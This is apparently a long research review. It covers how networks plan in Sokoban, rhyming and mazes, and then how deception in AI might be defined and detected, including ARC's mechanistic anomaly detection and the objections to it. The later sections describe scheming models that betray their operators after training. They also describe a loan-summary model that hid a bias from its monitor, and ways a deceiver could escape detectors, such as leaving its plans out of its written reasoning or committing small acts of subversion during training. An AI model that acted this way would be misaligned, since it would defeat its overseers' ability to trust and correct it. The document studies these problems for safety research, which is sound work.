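Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a network plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. For each, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never.

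Probes given only the 32 activations at a square predicted the answers to both questions far better than probes given the board itself. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate as the network kept computing. In some examples, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In others, the network dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and built a longer one.

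For the causal test, they designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They then added a probe's own weights to the activations at chosen squares,

*g*′ = *g* + *w_k*,

using the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the routes on the probe's map are really the network's plan, it should now take the long way around. When the routes were the player's own, it did so 90 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the layer. When they were routes for a box, it did so 56 percent of the time in the first layer and 81 percent in the third. Random weights of similar size also worked about 30 percent of the time for the player's routes, with a very wide spread, but only 4 percent of the time for box routes in the third layer.

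These results show that the network uses its represented routes. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. It consists of examples in which a route improved, and a network could replace a blocked route without scoring any routes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had the same difficulty with a DRC they had trained. When they changed the box moves that the network represented, the moves it made also changed, so they were confident that it had a plan. But they found no sign that it held several plans at once and no mechanism for comparing plans, and they called their evidence for search very limited. In the terms used here, the network was planning, but nobody had yet found an internal search.

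### What the weights do

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of this second network and found a comparison. They inspected all 96 channels and concluded that 59 of them hold the plan. A high number at a square in one of the "box right" channels means that a box will move right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later move until the earlier one is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

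To check that these channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had carried over from earlier moves, which lowered the network's solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the box-movement channels also made the network take a different next action 86 percent of the time, slightly more often than editing with the earlier study's probes did.

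The network builds its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that compute a new number for each square from the old numbers at that square and its eight neighbors. Each kernel applies the same weights everywhere on the board. Kernels near the input detect boxes, targets and the player, and activate a few squares next to them. Other kernels extend these path fragments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The kernels that let a path turn have smaller weights, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative numbers that stop a path from running through them.

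The same kernels remove bad paths. When a path reaches a dead end, the number there becomes negative. The backward kernels carry this negative number toward the start of the path and weaken each square in turn. Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative number positive. This stopped the next square from weakening in 85 percent of cases for long-term channels and 49 percent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative numbers in short-term channels.

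If two routes remain, the network chooses between them by having directions suppress each other at each square. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of "down" and "right" at one square. In each round, suppose that each strength keeps a share *s* of itself and loses a share *c* of its rival:

*a*′ = *sa* − *cb*,  *b*′ = *sb* − *ca*.

Each round then multiplies the difference between them by *s* + *c* and their sum by *s* − *c*. By the end of training, the weights in the real network averaged about 0.5 for *s* and 0.2 for *c*. With these values, the difference as a share of the sum grows by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, every round. If "down" starts with 51 percent of the total and "right" with 49, "down" has 80 percent after four rounds, and "right" is below zero after five. The real network has many other inputs and squashes its numbers into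 a fixed range, but it behaves the same way. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, and within a few steps the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed.

They therefore describe the strength of a path as a value function, the planning term for a rule that scores how good an option is. The same number at each square records where a box will go and determines whether the network keeps that path.

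### How it differs from a textbook search

A classical search program keeps a description of the whole board, updates it for each imagined move, and stores a score for each line of play. The Sokoban network has no single description of the state it is planning from. It handles each box separately, and the plan for a box is spread over the squares the box will cross, so parts of the plan can contradict one another until the stronger parts suppress the weaker. Each layer has its own plan and its own value function. Information can travel only one square per layer, so repeating the plan across layers lets a path grow by several squares before each move. The value of a path emerges as positive and negative activations spread along it in both directions and settle, rather than being stored as one number.

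Someone who looked only for a list of complete plans, each with a score, would have found nothing. This may partly explain why researchers found so little evidence of search in the same network in 2024. A researcher can infer from the textbook idea of search that some comparison should exist, but can't reliably predict what it will look like.

The network's preferences also differ from what its training would suggest. Training rewarded it for finishing a level, gave it a smaller reward for each box on a target, and subtracted 0.1 for every step, which should favor short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that path strength does not depend on length. The network usually takes short routes because they usually connect first. To test this, the researchers set the network's starting activations so that two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each had two squares left to go.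 The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

An observer who said that the network wants the shortest route would be right on nearly every ordinary level but wrong here. The kernel account predicts both the rule and the exception. Taufeeque and colleagues still describe the result with a goal, saying that the network values a valid plan closer to completion, but they could only choose that description after they had found the mechanism.

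They also present the network as a learned optimizer, and say that it settles whether such agents exist. When two routes compete, the network generates alternatives, gives them strengths and keeps the stronger, which is a search on a reasonable reading of the definition. It is less clear whether the network has the "explicitly represented" objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. Some channels mark the targets, but no part of the network is known to measure how well a complete plan would solve the level. Its bias toward short routes is a side effect of how the kernels extend paths. A defender could reply that the objective is distributed over the target channels and the kernels. The two sides would then disagree about the definition but predict the same moves.

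The explanation is incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, though Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the network's moves only through the plan. They can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Sometimes shifting the player by one square changes the network's route, for no reason they can find.

### A repair that did not mention the goal

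The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. It can solve some larger boards if its moves are read out in a suitable way. On one type of level, it succeeded at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. A person who knew only its goal could say that it was still trying to solve the larger levels but no longer could. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the activations in the path channels fade as a path got longer, until the path stopped growing after 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain these activations by 1.2, the network solved the level at 40 by 40.

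A small change can matter so much because its effect compounds from square to square. Suppose each square passes on 80 percent of its activation to the next. After 15 squares, 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 percent, is left. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96 percent, and 0.96¹⁵ is about 54 percent. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112 percent, so the activation would grow with distance. The 80 percent is only an illustration, and the real network caps its activations. But when Taufeeque and colleagues used a factor of 1.4 on the large board, the plan got stuck in a loop that the network could not erase, and the numbers on other squares changed chaotically.

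The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use explanations in this way, though here a person did the work. The explanation showed what good play depended on and where it would fail, and it suggested a repair. The concept of a plan helped identify which activations were fading, but the concept of a goal added nothing beyond the fact that the level was unsolved.

### Looking ahead in chess

In 2024, before the Sokoban weights were understood, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported mechanistic evidence that a very strong chess network looks a few moves ahead. This is evidence of planning but not of internal search. Bush and colleagues similarly describe the result as evidence of look-ahead that leaves open whether the network can plan more generally.

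The more complete explanations that followed were of networks that play Sokoban, which is simpler than chess because the player has no opponent whose replies a plan must allow for. Taufeeque and colleagues group the chess work with studies that explain a particular mechanism and leave most of the algorithm unexplained. So the chess result makes it more plausible that a mechanism connects a chess network's many games with its many wins, as ARC conjectures, but it falls far short of describing that mechanism.

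### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Choosing a rhyming word before starting a line of verse would help it end the line with a rhyme. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does something like this, and that the information guiding the rhyme moves to the line break before the second line begins. They used transcoders, additional networks that learn to imitate parts of the model in a more readable form. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that this work is limited because it establishes causes by experiment on one prompt at a time, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input.

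Training transcoders takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used methods that need less to study the open model families Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, ending for instance in "fright", and let it write the second, which might end in "night". They tested separately whether a probe can read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break and whether those activations steer what the model writes.

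In all three families, probe accuracy in reading the rhyme at the line break, relative to the position just after it, increased with model size. In Gemma-3, the advantage rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In ordinary prose, probes could not predict a token eight places ahead any better than by guessing common words. Ma and Rui note that the rhyme results, though they look like planning, could also arise if the line break simply collects information from the word before it and nothing later uses that information.

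To test what causes the rhyme, researchers ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes and copied the activations at one position from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the rhyme word in early layers redirected the second line, but this stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, copying the activations at the line break began to work. At the best layer, it changed the rhyme 63 percent of the time, though this estimate comes from only five pairs of lines and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 78 percent. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, copying the activations at the line break almost never changed the rhyme, although probes could read the rhyme there. The second line continued to depend on the rhyme word itself in these models.

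Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma to five attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect. When they replaced the output of all five and let only the information from the rhyme word differ, the rhyme changed 57 percent of the time. That is 90 percent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

This is strong evidence about where the rhyme information goes, but weaker evidence of a plan, because the test counts any word with the new rhyme as a success. The activations at the line break could hold "night", the word the model will write, or only the sound it must match. If they hold only the sound, the model is carrying a constraint forward and may not have chosen a word at all. Either way, the explanation is in terms of positions, layers and heads. The idea of planning led Ma and Rui to look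 at the line break, but they didn't use the concepts of a goal or search to explain what they found there. A model that rereads the rhyme word whenever it needs to, as Qwen3 and Llama-3 seem to, can rhyme just as well without storing anything at the line break, so good rhymes alone are not evidence of this kind of plan.

### Plans in a language model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read longer plans from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as text and moved one square at a time toward a marked goal. Before each move it could reason in writing. A decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once from the activations at three tokens, either before or after this reasoning.

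After the reasoning, the best decoder got the next move right 66.5 percent of the time. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it, but only slightly in absolute terms. Decoders got all of the first five moves right 7.3 percent of the time, and all of the first seven 3.8 percent. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1 percent of the time, so the activations clearly contain some information about later moves.

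It is hard to say how much of this is a plan. Before the reasoning, the same decoder got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time. If its errors at each step were independent and equally common, it would get five in a row right about 1.2 percent of the time (0.415⁵). The actual figure is six times higher, so correct predictions come in runs. A stored plan would cause that, but so would long straight corridors, because a decoder that had read only the direction and rough distance of the goal would often be right to predict "right" five times. Arghal and colleagues found that bigger decoders did not do consistently better, which suggests that the decoder isn't solving the maze itself. But it could still be turning a coarse sense of direction into a list of moves.

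No experiment showed that the model uses the plans that the decoder reads. Arghal and colleagues changed the position of the player or the goal in one run and copied the resulting activations into another. Copying them in a single layer, at the tokens where their probes worked, had no effect. The model's choice changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the map's tokens or just before the model gave its move. The model must therefore use the map somewhere.

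The concept of a goal explains more in this study than in any of the others. Arghal and colleagues used another probe to reconstruct the model's internal picture of the maze, then checked whether its mistakes would have been correct moves in that picture. On average, 58 percent of moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. They take this to mean that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This explanation takes Dennett's intentional stance. However, the model has only four moves to choose from, and often more than one is good, so some mistakes would be right in the reconstructed maze by chance. The real maze also accounts for the model's moves better overall. Averaged over maze sizes, 87 percent of its moves were right in the real maze and 82.5 percent in the reconstructed one.

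In a simpler experiment, the maze contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. The assigned goal doesn't explain this. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, one could say that the model has a second, weaker goal, or that the word "key" makes it more likely to move toward the key. Nobody has yet found the mechanism that would make one description more useful than the other.

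### Concepts for finding and words for stating

These studies support two readings, which are easier to reconcile than they seem. The first is that researchers needed the concept of planning to find the mechanisms. A DRC produces thousands of activations for each move, and nothing marks the ones that represent where a box will go. Bush and colleagues chose what to probe for by asking what a Sokoban planner would have to represent. Ma and Rui compared the line break with later positions because a plan for the second line should exist before that line begins.

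The Sokoban work suggests that a modest concept was enough to find the mechanisms. Taufeeque and colleagues began with the idea that some activations represent future moves, and with Bush and colleagues' suggestion that routes grow from both ends. In their acknowledgments, they say they would not have noticed that their mechanisms matched the components of classical planning if a colleague had not insisted on a short takeaway. So they used the terms "transition model" and "value function" to organize the findings after the fact.

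Some of this structure can be found automatically. To see whether it also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a procedure that labels a channel as part of the plan if it predicts future moves accurately enough. On the original network, the procedure's labels for box and player channels agreed fairly well with their own, with an F1 score of 74 percent (the score combines missed and mistaken labels). It also found similar plan channels in the four new networks. The procedure uses no concept of a goal or of search, but it does need a list of the future actions worth predicting, which in Sokoban are moves in four directions. Nobody has such a list for an AI system that writes software, buys services and persuades people, and deciding what belongs on it might take some idea of what the system is trying to achieve.

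On the other reading, the finished account needs none of the vocabulary that helped to produce it. The network updates its activations by a fixed rule. Roughly, the new activations *h* are

*h* = *o* ⊙ tanh(*f* ⊙ *c* + *i* ⊙ *j*),

where *c* is a memory from the previous round, ⊙ multiplies the numbers at each square, and *o*, *f*, *i* and *j* come from applying kernels to the input and the earlier activations. Each planning term in the account refers to some part of this calculation.

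| Planning term | Restatement |
|---|---|
| Plan | The activations of 59 channels across the board |
| Transition model | Kernels that raise the number at the next square along a path or around a turn |
| Value of a path | The size of its activations |
| Backtracking | Negative numbers that the same kernels pass along a path |
| Choosing a route | Negative weights between channels for different directions |

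A reader would predict the same moves from either column alone, because Taufeeque and colleagues identified each term with the part of the network it describes. The account is still incomplete in both vocabularies. Twenty-one channels remain unlabeled, and simplifying the account by replacing the memory *c* with its average at the start of each move lowers the solve rate by 21 percent. These gaps remain because nobody has fully worked out the mechanism, and describing it in terms of goals would not fill them.

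The planning terms are justified when an explanation has to cover more than one design. All five DRCs have channels and kernels, so those terms can describe their common structure. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban ResNet, which may have learned something entirely different. Describing what it shares with a DRC requires a phrase such as "it represents future moves, and these affect what it does now". This is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, and it supports keeping the concept of a plan. It gives less support to the concept of a goal, because the phrase is true of both networks whatever they are planning for.

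For premise 2, the Sokoban network is the best available counterexample to the claim that an explanation of planning must state a goal. The rhyme study also counts against that claim, but it explains only where one piece of information travels. The maze study supports the claim, though it refers to goals in place of a mechanism that nobody has found. None of these studies needed a formal theory of agency, but they also didn't produce the kind of formal explanation ARC wants, which would estimate from a network's weights how often it solves its puzzles.

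All of these tasks are also short, and the researchers knew the goal in advance from the targets on the board, the rhyme, or the goal's position on the map. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that if language model agents search internally, people will be able to find, audit and correct their goals, but a worrying case would be one where nobody knew the goal beforehand. The work that comes closest to studying longer tasks is *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026), which followed language models through several turns of research, programming and work with tables, and skipped individual layers to see what depended on them. In later turns, the models' output depended on more of their layers, including deeper ones. The study does not identify a plan or a goal in any layer, and no one has yet published an explanation of either for a frontier model pursuing a long task.

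## Whether deception can be identified without beliefs and intentions

Taufeeque and colleagues could describe how a network plans in Sokoban without settling what it wants. Deception is harder to describe this way because the word ordinarily refers to what the deceiver believes and intends. If premise 2 is true of any behavior, it should be true of deception. ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection avoids the problem by leaving out beliefs and intentions and checking only whether a model is producing a good-looking result in the way it usually does.

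### False, misleading and deceptive outputs

If a model gives a wrong answer about an event after its training data ends, anyone who knows the facts can tell that the answer is false without knowing anything about the model. An output is misleading if it leaves somebody with a false belief. A true but selective statement can mislead people, just as a stick insect's shape misleads birds. To recognize that an output is misleading, an observer has to know what the audience believes but not what the speaker believes.

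In the strict sense, deception depends on what the speaker is trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone else a false belief in order to achieve something. It distinguishes this from knowingly saying something false, which requires a belief but no wish to mislead. For example, an actor who claims on stage to be the prince of Denmark knowingly says something false without deceiving the audience.

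| Kind of output | Mentions the model's beliefs? | Mentions the model's aims? |
|---|---|---|
| False | No | No |
| Misleading | No, only the audience's | No |
| Knowingly false | Yes | No |
| Strategically deceptive | Yes | Yes |

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues have defined the last of these precisely. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies their definition to a small war game. One player, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees only that choice and decides whether to attack, scoring a point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller scores 2 points if it is not attacked, and 1 more for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

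In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending, whereas it would get 1 by retreating, because the opponent would then attack. Under the definition, a signaller *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition φ if

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. *S* does not believe φ.

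An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. The opponent doesn't attack the weak signaller, just as it wouldn't attack a strong one, but it would have attacked had it seen that the signaller was weak. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another policy would have been good enough for it had the outcome been guaranteed. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 points, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. All three conditions for deception are therefore met.

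These definitions refer only to behavior, so a program can check them. Sahbane and colleagues used such a program to go through every possible situation in two small games and to stop a learning agent from adopting deceptive policies.

But the behavioral notion of belief captures less than the ordinary one. The signaller defends whether it observes that it is strong or that it is weak, so by this definition it has no belief about its own type. The third condition holds for that reason, rather than because the signaller knows it is weak. Intention is also hard to apply to a trained network, since it depends on which other policy the agent would have chosen. Like agency in Kenton and colleagues' account, intention may be a property of the network and its training together.

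Researchers can define deception formally without a general theory of agency, at least in a game where someone has listed the variables, payoffs and alternative policies, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

### Why labels already need beliefs

A deception detector that reads a model's activations would be most useful when the model's behavior shows no sign of deception. To test one, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't have enough of these examples.

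They borrow a scale from research on animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may have learned only that whining opens doors. Only the poker player's deception is strategic, because she bluffs based on what she expects her opponent to think and would play differently if she expected something else. One way to test whether the dog is being strategic is to watch what it does when its owner is plainly skeptical. If it keeps whining, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

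The same doubt applies to a model that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some applicants more harshly. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, because the task was narrow, but either could produce the same summaries.

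Many deception tests put the model in a story. In one from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and three rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from actual users. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often answered "AI safety researcher." If the model takes the exchange for fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

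A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Gemini's claim to be Qwen is false and contradicts what it says elsewhere, but it may be honest.

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's predictive view of belief. An observer who knows two of three things about an agent (its beliefs, its desires and its actions) can often work out the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so its actions show what it believes. Nobody knows which desires to assume for a language model, and its beliefs change with the prompt. In a plain conversation it only makes statements, so when two of them conflict, there is no other action to show which one it believes.

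Most attempts to avoid the problem run into it again. Researchers who look for statements known to be false still need to know whether the model believes them. They can train a false belief into a model, but they must then check that the model holds it, using the same methods as for any other belief. A model's written reasoning sometimes states an intention to deceive, which is a good label for deception. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognize the writing, and could miss a model that leaves its plans out of its written reasoning. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act in complicated environments, where a model's actions can contradict its statements.

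The argument is about labels. Anyone who calls an example strategically deceptive is making a claim about beliefs and aims, but a method for detecting such examples doesn't necessarily have to make the same claim.

### Checking for the usual mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs no examples of deception to get started. It needs a set of trusted cases, in which people are confident that nearly every good-looking result really was good. Let *f*(*x*) measure the result on an input *x*, for instance whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. Researchers find an explanation π of how *f* varies on the trusted inputs. For a new input *x*\*, they ask how much of the deviation

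*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms in π. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. This version looks for inputs, strange or not, that the model handles in an unusual way.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano applies the idea to a network that predicts videos and secretly wants as many paperclips as possible. During training, the network predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion that will lead to more paperclips. Both behaviors use the same parts of the network, but in training the predictions vary because the network's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. After deployment, they vary with its strategy.

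A toy formula, which is not Christiano's, shows how a test could separate the two. Let *b* be what the network believes the video will show and *s* the answer that would best serve its plan. Let *d* be 0 when it answers honestly and 1 when it does not. Its output is

*y* = (1 − *d*) · *b* + *d* · *s*.

In the trusted cases *d* is always 0, so an explanation that treats *d* as the constant 0 accounts for every prediction. If *d* is 1 in a new case and *s* differs from *b*, that explanation implies the output *b*, but the network outputs *s*, so the test flags the case. The test would work just as well if *b*, *s* and *d* were unlabeled sums of activations and nobody knew that one of them represented a decision to lie.

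A real explanation would contain many mechanisms, and nobody would know which of them were bad. Christiano's rule therefore assumes the worst. Suppose *N* separate mechanisms can each produce the picture of the diamond, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p_N* in the trusted cases. The owner of the vault chooses a small number ε that she is confident is larger than the share of these pictures due to tampering. Any set *S* of mechanisms for which

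Σ_{*k* in *S*} *p_k* ≥ (1 − ε) · (*p*₁ + … + *p_N*)

could be the full list of good mechanisms. For a new case, the rule uses whichever of these sets explains it least well. If even one of them fails to explain the picture, the owner treats the picture as suspect.

When only one mechanism can operate at a time, the rule amounts to flagging every mechanism that produced at most a share ε of the trusted pictures. Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in 97 percent of these cases, the AI stopped a thief in 2.9 percent, and a thief tampered with the cameras in 0.1 percent. The rule flags only the tampering if ε is 0.5 percent, but it also flags the AI's defense if ε is 5 percent.

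The owner needs an ε larger than the share of bad cases but smaller than the share of each good mechanism, and such a number may not exist. Christiano imagines a billion equally important mechanisms with ε at one in a billion, so the rule can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. He thinks these false alarms are manageable, since the owner could lower ε or ask the AI for plans that rely on the usual mix of mechanisms. The rule also needs a limit on what counts as part of an explanation. If a part could exclude individual cases as well as whole mechanisms, someone could always exclude the case in question, and the rule would flag everything.

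### A deceiver that was there in training

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning might also cause the good behavior in training, for example because the model has read about anomaly detection. The reasoning would then be part of π. Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, described such a model on the podcast AXRP (2023). It repeatedly checks whether it would get away with murder, and the answer is always no in training but eventually yes in deployment.

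Christiano replied that the explanation can leave out the question as long as the answer never changes. An explanation that replaces the answer with the constant "tell the truth" covers the trusted cases equally well, just as treating *d* as 0 did in the formula. A fuller explanation that includes how the model arrives at the answer would also cover the betrayal. But the rule uses the explanation that does worst on the new case, so the betrayal still counts as unexplained.

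This reply works only if the model was honest in nearly all the trusted cases. Matolcsi worries that a scheming model may already have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training. If these made up more than ε of the behavior, an explanation with *d* fixed at 0 would no longer cover enough of it. Every acceptable explanation might then have to include the reasoning that sets *d*, and the betrayal would count as normal.

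Matolcsi also points out that a schemer that turns on its makers is, described broadly enough, acting for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever would help it gain power. This is a problem for explaining the model by its goal, because "it wants power" accounts for the good behavior and the betrayal equally well. An explanation of how the model's answers depend on its internal numbers might distinguish the two.

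Ramana Kumar suggested another reason the explanation might fail to separate a real diamond from a fake. The predictor might contain something that behaves like our idea of a persisting object in training but differs from it in rare cases. An explanation built on this alien concept could then cover both. Christiano could not see how this would happen. The rule applies to every part of π that explains the training data, so one explanation that covers both cases does no harm if another covers only the real diamond. He asked for a concrete example, even one that used fictional physics.

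Kumar also doubted that anything could count as a counterexample. It would need a predictor that knows the diamond is in danger while the usual explanation of its reassuring picture still applies, and he thought these conditions contradict each other. If he is right, ARC has defined the concept of belief rather than avoided it, since saying that the predictor knows that something is wrong would mean that the usual explanation of the picture no longer applies. Christiano answered that any of the plan's several steps could fail, and that the last is hard to judge until someone has worked out the first, a formal notion of explanation. If the definition works, it gives the owner one thing she wanted from a theory of the model's beliefs, without using the model's goals.

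### Good results that come about in new ways

If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, a clever defense against a thief is as unfamiliar as tampering. The test may flag both, because it detects departures from the usual mechanism, whether or not they are bad. The commenter Vaniver thought important cases were typically like this. In Vaniver's example, people want a new cancer drug to work for an unusual reason, since existing drugs don't work well enough. Christiano replied that they still want the patient to *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy.

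According to Matolcsi, people at ARC disagreed about how often such false alarms would occur. He expected one whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others thought only something more outlandish would cause one. He doubts the disagreement was about anything definite, because no algorithm existed.

Christiano's post gives three reasons to continue anyway. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do things that no human can. If the worry is deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar case for people to examine. The third reason, which he considers the most important, is that a second sensor might distinguish a new defense from tampering.

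Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If the AI stops the thief, the diamond's safety causes both good readings. If the thief fakes both readings, their common cause is the thief's plan. So one can try to locate "the diamond is safe" by tracing the causes of both readings back to where they first meet.

A simplified calculation shows how the rule would use this. Let *D* be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise, and let *R* be 1 if a robber tampers. Suppose that the camera reads *aD* + *a*′*R* and the plate reads *bD* + *b*′*R*. If *D* and *R* are uncorrelated, which is the default in a heuristic argument, then

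Cov(camera, plate) = *ab* · Var(*D*) + *a*′*b*′ · Var(*R*).

Tampering was rare in the trusted cases, so an acceptable explanation may drop the second term but not the first. Christiano also requires the explanation to account for each reading separately in the new case. The rule is then to find the acceptable explanation that accounts for as little of the agreement between the readings as possible.

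If the AI has used a new defense, the explanation can't account for either reading unless it includes "the defense kept the diamond safe". It already links the diamond's safety to the agreement between the readings, so it also explains the agreement, and the case passes the test. If a thief has faked both readings, the explanation can include how the tampering affected each reading and still leave out the term that makes them agree. The test then flags the case because the agreement is unexplained.

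Two sensors can't solve the whole problem. If a thief puts a replica of the right weight on the plate, the replica causes both readings, much as the diamond did. Whether the test flags the replica depends on whether the explanation distinguishes it from the diamond. Christiano put the idea aside until ARC knew more about what its explanations would look like.

ARC's other proposal was to detect tampering by its fragility, since half-finished tampering makes sensors disagree. Matolcsi describes a case in which this test would wrongly flag an honest AI. A robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them all. If half of the AI's actions were removed, some cameras would show the truth and others the robber's fake images, so the readings would disagree. ARC acknowledged this weakness but had not proposed a solution when Matolcsi wrote.

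### Simpler versions and early tests

ARC often worked on an easier problem that doesn't require deciding what counts as deception. People have a slow, trusted model *T* and train a faster, smarter model *U* to do the same tasks. An anomaly is any case in which *U*'s answer differs from the one *T* would have given. A detector has to flag anomalies in about the time *U* takes, without running *T*.

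That makes the question precise, but Matolcsi doubts that it makes the question easier. Suppose *T* plays perfect chess by searching every line to the end, and *U* is a strong chess network. They often choose the same move. To notice when *U* plays badly on purpose, one would apparently need to match parts of the network to parts of an astronomically long search, and he can't imagine how to do this.

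Even the idea that two known mechanisms can be told apart is a conjecture. Christiano illustrates it with a test for prime numbers, which checks whether *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime *n* passes for every *x*, but so do some numbers that are not prime, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number can therefore pass for two quite different reasons, and a small change to the test happens to distinguish them quickly. In 2022 Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms couldn't be distinguished quickly, but he couldn't explain why none should exist, and he asked for counterexamples.

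He also proposed practicing on models with backdoors, which engineers train to misbehave on certain inputs. This gives a clear right answer without any claim about the model's intentions, so it avoids the labeling problem. But it also leaves out strategic deception. Smith and colleagues think that such a model is probably just responding to a trigger, and a detector that catches it might not catch a model that schemes.

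EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has tried something similar on "quirky" language models, trained to behave differently depending on whether the prompt contains the name Alice or Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors using the models' activations worked well on some tasks but not all. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, although the researchers had trained both in the same way. The detectors did well when the average activations for Alice and for Bob were far apart, and those averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral.

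This suggests that the detectors responded to a general shift in the activations rather than a change of mechanism. They had no explanation π to compare with the new case, because nobody can yet produce one. The results are discouraging for current methods, but they provide little evidence about the method ARC has in mind.

### Deception with no deceptive part

In a 2023 essay on what he calls deep deceptiveness, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that a model could end up deceiving researchers even if they could recognize deceptive thoughts inside it and train them away.

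1. Given what an AI is trying to achieve, it is often true that deceiving its operators would help.
2. A capable AI has general methods for discovering and using whatever would help.
3. These methods are useful on innocent tasks too, so training cannot remove them without making the AI much less capable.

Therefore, an AI can come to deceive its operators through reasoning in which no single step is deceptive.

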